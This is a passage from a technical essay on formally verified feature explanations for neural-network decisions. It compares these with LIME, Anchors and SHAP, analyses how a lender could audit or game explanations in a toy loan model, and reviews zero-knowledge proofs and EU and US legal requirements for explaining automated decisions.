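One precaution is to demand a margin, for example by searching for s ≤ 0.01 instead of s ≤ 0. A margin restores the guarantee only if it exceeds a proven upper bound on the deployed program's rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting parameters does not solve the problem, and they suggest using quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

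One can also verify the program code directly, but the tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. The best, CBMC, gave the correct result on 41% and raised many false alarms. A false alarm would only keep an unnecessary feature in an explanation. More seriously, the verifier PeSCo wrongly reported 10 to 27 properties as true, depending on how it modelled the mathematical library. Such an error would certify an insufficient set of features.

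The counterexamples for minimality avoid all this if the auditor runs them on the deployed system.

### Testing heuristic explanations

The same query can check a set of features from any source. Marques-Silva mentions a heuristic explanation that was consistent with both a declined and an approved loan application. In the loan network, "Income = 1" is also consistent with both outcomes.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) presents a tool that applies this test. In the paper's example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The dataset also contains a toad that lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

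If a set fails, the tool repairs it by running deletion on all the features. It tries removing the features in the heuristic explanation last, so that they are more likely to stay. If a set passes, the tool runs deletion on only that set to remove whatever is unnecessary. For the viper, the repaired explanation has six conditions and keeps only two of the original four.

A repair can also drop every feature in the original explanation. Suppose the tool repairs {x1} in the loan network, where x1 is income, x2 is the repayment record and x3 is postcode. If it tests x2, x3 and x1 in that order, it frees x2, keeps x3 and frees x1, which leaves {x3}. If it tests x3 first, the result is {x1, x2}.

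The experiments used boosted trees on five datasets and let the free features take any values. The table gives the share of explanations that were not sufficient and the share that were minimal. The rest were sufficient but contained unnecessary features.

| Dataset | LIME: not sufficient | LIME: minimal | Anchors: not sufficient | Anchors: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 17.9% |
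| lending | 24.0% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 71.9% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 13.9% |
| german (credit) | 85.3% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

A test took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, so there is little reason to skip it when a solver can handle the model. Many of the anchors were too short. On the german data they averaged 2.2 features, while the repaired or reduced explanations averaged 9.0. Length is a weaker reason for LIME's failures, because the researchers gave LIME the number of features in a minimal explanation.

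Many of these failures would probably no longer count if the check used rules to exclude impossible inputs, as happened with anchors on binarized networks. Yu and colleagues, who tested such rules, also found that the great majority of the heuristic explanations that passed were not minimal.

### Anchors against new backgrounds

Wu and colleagues tested Anchors on images without a verifier. They computed anchors for 100 MNIST and 100 GTSRB images, kept the pixels in each anchor and replaced the background with other images from the same dataset. An anchor passed if no replacement changed the decision.

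| Replacements per image | MNIST anchors that held | GTSRB anchors that held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 |

After one replacement, the network classified a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The anchors contained, on average, 495 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and 558 of the 1,024 in a GTSRB image, more than half in both cases.

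The result shows that the precision that Anchors guarantees falls well short of sufficiency, but it doesn't show that Anchors failed to meet that guarantee. An anchor with a precision of 99.9%, far above the usual threshold of 95%, would hold across 1,000 independent replacements only 37% of the time. At exactly 95%, it would hold across ten replacements 60% of the time, and the observed rates were higher. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites a more direct criticism, a formal analysis that found Anchors' estimates of its own accuracy unrealistically high.

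Wu and colleagues report 100% robustness for VeriX's explanations in the same comparison, but that figure refers to changes of at most 5% per pixel on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. They don't report testing the explanations against new backgrounds, and many might fail such a test. They left LIME out of the comparison because robustness is not its main goal.

### SHAP scores and relevance

SHAP scores features individually, so someone must select the highest-scoring ones to get a set that the query can check. Critics instead compare the scores with relevance, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation. In Marques-Silva's regression tree, the only relevant feature is the one with a SHAP score of 0.

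SHAP scores can fairly be defended as measures of average effects that are misused as tests of relevance. In the tree, revealing the third feature alone lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 1/4, and its score reflects that drop. The feature counts as irrelevant only because the first feature already determines the output. This defence doesn't help an auditor who was told that a score of 0 means a feature had no part in the decision.

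Marques-Silva argued in 2026 that the fault lies in the game to which SHAP applies Shapley values, not in Shapley values themselves. In SHAP's game, the value of a set of features is the expected output when those features are known. A logic-based game can instead give a set the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if not. For the loan applicant at (1, 1, 1), postcode completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders in which the features can be added, and income and repayment record do so in one each. Their scores are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, compared with SHAP's 0.50, 0.42 and 0.42. In the logic-based game, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

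Computing exact scores requires knowing which sets of features are sufficient, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. The practical version that Marques-Silva describes uses samples of the model's behaviour to decide which sets are sufficient, so its scores are not proven for inputs outside the sample.

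## Whether a guaranteed explanation makes a decision easier to audit

An auditor who has checked an explanation knows that it is true, but how much it helps them judge the decision depends largely on who chose the explanation.

### The case for proof

The argument for verified explanations begins with high-stakes uses such as credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, where people act on explanations and a wrong one can do more harm than none. An applicant refused credit may spend a year improving something that made no difference to the decision, or drop a complaint that would have succeeded. Marques-Silva writes that explanations without guarantees foster distrust rather than trust in such settings.

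Heuristic explanations can contradict one another. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats the original Anchors experiments on income, recidivism and Lending Club loans, and finds in all three datasets pairs of anchors that can apply to the same person but predict different outcomes. Sufficient sets proved over the whole feature space cannot conflict like this, because the network would have to give the same input two decisions. If each proof covers only inputs within a set distance of the one being explained, conflict is ruled out only for inputs that both proofs cover.

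A proved explanation is also easier to contest, since a single case could refute it. If a lender claims that top income guarantees approval, a refused applicant with top income can show that the claim is false without access to the network. No single case could refute a SHAP score of 0.42. An auditor who has the weights can recheck the whole claim with a verifier.

These advantages are greatest when the free features may take any value, which is also the hardest case to compute. Marques-Silva dates the first experiments of this kind on neural networks to 2019 and reports no observable improvement since. Methods with a distance limit can handle larger networks, but a refused applicant can then refute the lender's claim only if their data are close enough to the original applicant's.

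### A true explanation that misleads

Suppose the lender truthfully reports income and repayment record, {x1, x2}, as the explanation for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), but omits that the postcode score alone would have been enough to get the loan.

A suspicious auditor might then run a simple fairness check by using the verifier to find out whether any postcode score makes the network refuse the loan when income and repayment record are both fixed at 1. The verifier returns UNSAT because s never falls below 0.5, so the lender passes this test too.

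The applicant at (0, 1, 1) has no income but a perfect repayment record. Here s = 0.5 and the network approves the loan. If the postcode score falls to 0, s becomes −0.5 and the network refuses the loan, so this applicant's approval depends on the postcode score.

The applicant at (1, 1, 1) is unusual because postcode makes no difference to the decision. This happens only when income and repayment record add up to more than 1.5, which is true of one-eighth of all possible combinations. In the other seven-eighths, the network approves an applicant with the highest postcode score and refuses the same applicant with the lowest. A lender who may choose which decisions to show the auditor could leave out every decision that depends on postcode.

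Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, separate two questions an auditor might ask about a sensitive feature. The first is whether the feature is necessary, meaning it occurs in every minimal explanation of the decision. The second is whether it is relevant, meaning it occurs in at least one.

| Applicant | Minimal explanations | Postcode necessary? | Postcode relevant? |
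|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | {x3}, {x1, x2} | no | yes |
| (0, 1, 1) | {x3} | yes | yes |
| (1, 1, 0.3) | {x1, x2} | no | no |

The simple fairness query uses one verifier call to check whether a feature is necessary, meaning that changing it alone can alter the decision. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), only a check for relevance reveals the role of postcode.

### Making omissions harder

The most thorough remedy is to list every minimal explanation. Marques-Silva mentions an algorithm called MARCO, which researchers have used widely for this. It works as follows:

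1. Pick a set of features that no earlier result has settled.
2. If the set is sufficient, remove features until it is minimal. Record it as an explanation and skip every set that contains it.
3. If the set is not sufficient, add features for as long as it stays insufficient. The features left out form a minimal contrastive set. Record that set, and skip every set that lies inside the enlarged one.
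4. Stop when no unsettled sets remain.

For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the algorithm records two explanations, {x3} and {x1, x2}, and two contrastive sets, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, given the full list, checking whether a feature is relevant takes time proportional to the list's length.

The list of minimal explanations for a decision can be very long. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 yes-or-no criteria. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 criteria form a minimal explanation, so there are 184,756 of them. Cooper and Amgoud found that dependencies between features can add many redundant explanations. And if the verifier times out on some sets of features, the auditor can't be sure that the list is complete.

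An auditor who cares about one feature can ask directly whether it is relevant. Huang and colleagues prove a result that can show this without first finding a minimal explanation. If a sufficient set contains the feature and stops being sufficient when the feature is removed, then every minimal explanation inside that set contains the feature. For example, the set {x1, x3} shows that postcode (x3) is relevant, because {x1, x3} is sufficient and {x1} is not.

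A negative answer is much harder to establish, because it requires ruling out every set of this kind. For neural networks, Huang and colleagues place the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the same class as finding a minimum explanation. They also prove that it is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, even though testing a single set is easy for them. For random forests, Marques-Silva describes a method that tests one candidate set at a time and uses each failure to guide the next attempt. It is orders of magnitude faster than writing the whole question as one logical formula. For neural networks, it is often more practical to search for a positive answer and treat a failed search as inconclusive.

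Fixing the traversal order in advance needs no extra verifier calls. A regulator could require lenders to test sensitive features last. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), this order returns {x3}. This rule can still miss a relevant feature in a larger network, but it prevents the lender from choosing an order after seeing the application.

A random order would also work if the lender couldn't influence the draw. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem for LIME, which relies on random samples. The lender commits to a secret number in advance, the applicant supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the samples. The same method could choose a traversal order. In the loan network, deletion misses postcode in a third of the orders, so the chance that three independent draws would all miss it is 1 in 27.

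To find out whether postcode ever matters, an auditor doesn't need an explanation at all. The verifier can search for two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions:

x1 = x1′, x2 = x2′, s > 0, s′ ≤ 0

Here s and s′ are the scores of the two applicants. The query contains two copies of the network, and almost every feature is free, so it can be far harder to solve than a query about one decision. But a single query covers every possible applicant. For the loan network it returns SAT, with a pair such as (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). One pair does not show how common the problem is, so the auditor would still have to measure that on real or simulated applications. For an audit concerned with discrimination, this query is a better starting point than any explanation of an individual decision.

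### When the lender and the auditor have opposing interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explaining decisions after the fact does not work when the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. Engineers debugging their own model want an informative explanation, whereas a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant cannot contest.

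The bank can also choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself, which gives it many possible explanations to pick from. In the German Credit data, which have 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the person's data that would have changed the decision. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations for the two models even when their predictions agreed.

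These experiments covered LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method called DiCE. Verified explanations avoid one problem that Bordt and colleagues raise, that nobody can say which explanation is correct, because a set of features either is sufficient or isn't. But the provider still has the freedom they describe. A lender can choose the traversal order, the distance limit and the rules about possible inputs, and report whichever true explanation is most convenient.

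A lender can even reshape the network to change which explanations are true. Suppose that income and repayment record add up to at least 0.1 for every real applicant. The lender adds one hidden unit, so that the score becomes

s − 10 · ReLU(0.1 − x1 − x2)

No real applicant's decision changes. But the network now refuses (0, 0, 1), an input no real applicant can have, so {x3} is no longer sufficient for the approval at (1, 1, 1). The minimal explanations become {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, which suggests a balanced policy where any two good values are enough. An auditor who excludes the impossible inputs will again find that {x3} is sufficient. The search for two applicants who differ only in postcode also still succeeds.

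Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is mostly good advice for verified explanations too, but ordinary queries can only find a bad decision, not prove that there is none. A verifier can do both, so it is useful even if the lender's explanations are not. In an adversarial audit, the auditor should choose the questions and run the verifier, and treat an explanation chosen by the lender only as a claim to check.

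### Proofs about secret weights

A verifier needs the network's weights, which lenders often regard as trade secrets. Disclosing the weights can also leak information about the training data. Lenders can avoid this disclosure by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why.

ExpProof applies zero-knowledge proofs to LIME explanations. A lender first publishes a commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the network's weights but ties the lender to them. With each decision, the lender proves that it ran LIME correctly on the committed network. In the experiments on neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A loan applicant learns that the explanation is LIME's output for that network, though that output may still be a poor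 guide to the decision.

The commitment would also be valuable for verified explanations. Without it, a lender could make decisions with one network and prove explanations for another. Yadav and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful explanation method does not prevent this swap.

*FairProof* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify that a network treats an individual fairly, but it claims to be practical only for small networks and tabular data. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) handles far larger networks with a system called PANDA, which proves that a decision is robust within a distance ε. PANDA is built on CROWN, the bounding method that FAME and other explanation tools use. The lender runs CROWN privately and then proves that each step of the calculation was valid.

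For a digit network with 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took just under four minutes on average, and checking it took about ten seconds. Computing the bounds without any secrecy took 0.44 seconds. The tests used versions of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that versions that do would slow proving by a small constant factor. The network's architecture is public in either case.

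A sufficiency query is a robustness query in which some features have a range of zero width, so PANDA should need little change to prove that a set of features is sufficient. To prove that the set is minimal, the lender could publish the counterexamples and prove what the committed network decides on each. However, CROWN's bounds are incomplete, so the lender may have to report a larger set than necessary. PANDA also rounds numbers to a fixed precision, and Zhong and colleagues have tested the effect of this rounding but not proved that it is harmless.

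A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't prevent selective reporting. An applicant who receives a valid proof for {x1, x2} still doesn't learn about {x3}. The auditor would need the right to choose which statements the lender has to prove.

### Correctness, fairness and proxies

A network's mistakes have sufficient explanations too. If the network approves a loan that the applicant cannot repay, a verifier can prove which features guaranteed the approval, but the proof doesn't show that the approval was sensible. A defender of verified explanations can reply that this is a useful division of labour, because the proof shows what the network does and people can then argue about whether it should do it.

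A guaranteed explanation is less useful to an auditor when a feature is a proxy for something else. Suppose a lender removes postcode from the inputs and adds the branch where the applicant applied. An explanation may then name the branch, but nothing in the network's equations connects branches with neighbourhoods or ethnic groups. If ethnicity is not an input, a verifier also can't search for two applicants who differ only in ethnicity. Finding a proxy requires data about people. Rules about which inputs are possible can add to the problem, because they allow income to replace postcode in an explanation when one implies the other.

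Bordt and colleagues give a medical example. A model that lacks data on smoking may base a diagnosis on age, and an explanation can then include only age, even if smoking caused the disease. A formally verified explanation has the same limit because it, too, can include only the model's inputs.

### Whether people can use these explanations

An explanation with hundreds of pixels is hard to read, although grouping pixels can help. Loan applications have far fewer features, but a proved explanation can still contain most of them. The more conditions an explanation has, the fewer other cases it applies to.

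No published user study appears to have tested explanations that a solver has proved. Wu and colleagues list usefulness to humans as a question for future work. The closest evidence comes from studies of Anchors, whose rules are meant to be sufficient but are not guaranteed to be.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict what a model would do. Thirty-two students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics saw examples of the model's decisions and predicted its output on new cases, then saw explanations and predicted again. On census data, they were right about 71% of the time before seeing explanations. Anchors raised this by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost 9, so the gain may be due to chance. LIME raised it by a statistically significant 11 points. On film reviews, neither method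 had a clear effect.

*MaNtLE* (2023) reports less encouraging results from a later study on the same census data. Anchors improved people's predictions in 19% of cases and worsened them in 31%, while LIME improved them in 15% and worsened them in 38%. Participants found the anchors informative but disliked how few cases they covered.

Studies with images have had mixed results. Participants in *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) trusted anchors drawn by people significantly more than those generated by the algorithm, and the paper concludes that anchors can convey very few of the reasons for a decision. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) builds anchors from recognisable concepts in an image. People who saw these anchors were better than people who saw a competing type of explanation at predicting whether the model would give an altered image the same label.

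A proof would remove one source of error in these tasks, since some anchors are false. It would not fix low coverage and could make it worse. Ignatiev and colleagues' repaired anchors for German credit decisions averaged nine features, and a loan officer who reads nine exact values learns very little about the next applicant. Widening the values into ranges seems the most promising remedy, but someone needs to test it on people.

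Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. This is a reason for researchers to be cautious about judging verified explanations by whether they look sensible.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation can help indicate whether a decision is wrong, even if nobody reads the explanation. For a small digit-recognition network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. For a version they trained to resist adversarial examples, the averages were 128 and 311. This is likely because wrong decisions tend to be close to the boundary between two classes, so the verifier has to fix more pixels to keep the decision from changing.

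Wu and colleagues also used explanation size to detect images outside the network's task. They gave a digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale and the same size, and compared the sizes of the explanations. They report the result as AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen non-digit image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit. Random guessing would score 50%. Explanation size scored 93% for the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs, both higher than the scores for the network's own confidence.

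Detecting wrong predictions was harder. Wu and colleagues collected 500 right and 500 wrong predictions for digits, and the same number for traffic signs. Explanation size alone was about as useful as confidence. A simple classifier that combined the two was 82% accurate on digits and 73% accurate on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%.

Such a warning would produce many false alarms, because most predictions are right. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time and the classifier is 82% accurate on both right and wrong predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, the classifier would flag 49 of the 60 wrong ones and 169 of the 940 right ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged predictions would be wrong. The flags could still help an auditor decide which cases to examine first.

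The method is also slow. Explaining one digit takes about half a minute or more, while the confidence score is available immediately. The smallest ε at which the decision changes might provide much of the same information with less computation, but Wu and colleagues compare explanation size only with confidence. A short explanation also does not indicate fairness, as {x3} shows.

### What the law requires

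In the European Union, the main provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person affected may demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bordt and colleagues explain that the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding, and that in 2022 it was still unsettled whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation.

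In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled much of what EU law requires when a company explains an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to submit it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

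The court's suggestion is closer to a contrastive set than to a sufficient one, and the difference matters for refusals. For the refused applicant at (0, 0, 0), the minimal explanations are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, so any explanation the lender gives must mention postcode. The minimal contrastive sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}. The lender can therefore truthfully tell the applicant that a better income and repayment record would have secured the loan, and leave out that a better postcode alone would have done so. For the approval at (1, 1, 1), postcode is in both contrastive sets but only one of the explanations. An auditor who asks for one set of each kind would learn about postcode in both cases. This is no longer certain with more features, but asking for both is a precaution that takes little extra effort.

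Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation that was not in the draft Bordt and colleagues analysed. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, when a decision that relies on such a system significantly affects a person. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

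An amendment adopted in 2026 moved the compliance deadline for most Annex III systems to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Its effect on Article 86 is less clear. That article is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems but depends on the same classification. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendment mostly cosmetic and thinks it only bought time. The European Commission's wider package of November 2025 also covers the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), so anyone relying on GDPR Articles 15 and 22 should check their current wording.

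In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice or tell the applicant how to obtain the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. It advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, but it forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason.

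A single minimal explanation does not fit these rules well. For the refusal at (0, 0, 0), {x1, x3} omits the repayment record, although the other minimal explanation includes it. Listing every relevant feature would avoid the omission but could easily produce more than four reasons. The lender would then need a way to rank them, which minimal explanations alone do not provide. Approved applicants receive no adverse-action notice, so the misleading explanation at (1, 1, 1) would normally come up only in an audit.

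None of these provisions mentions formally verified explanations, and no regulator appears to have asked for one. The closest official document may be ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. A lender could use it when proving a distance-restricted explanation, since the underlying query is the same as in a robustness check, but the standard does not cover how to explain a decision to the person it affects.
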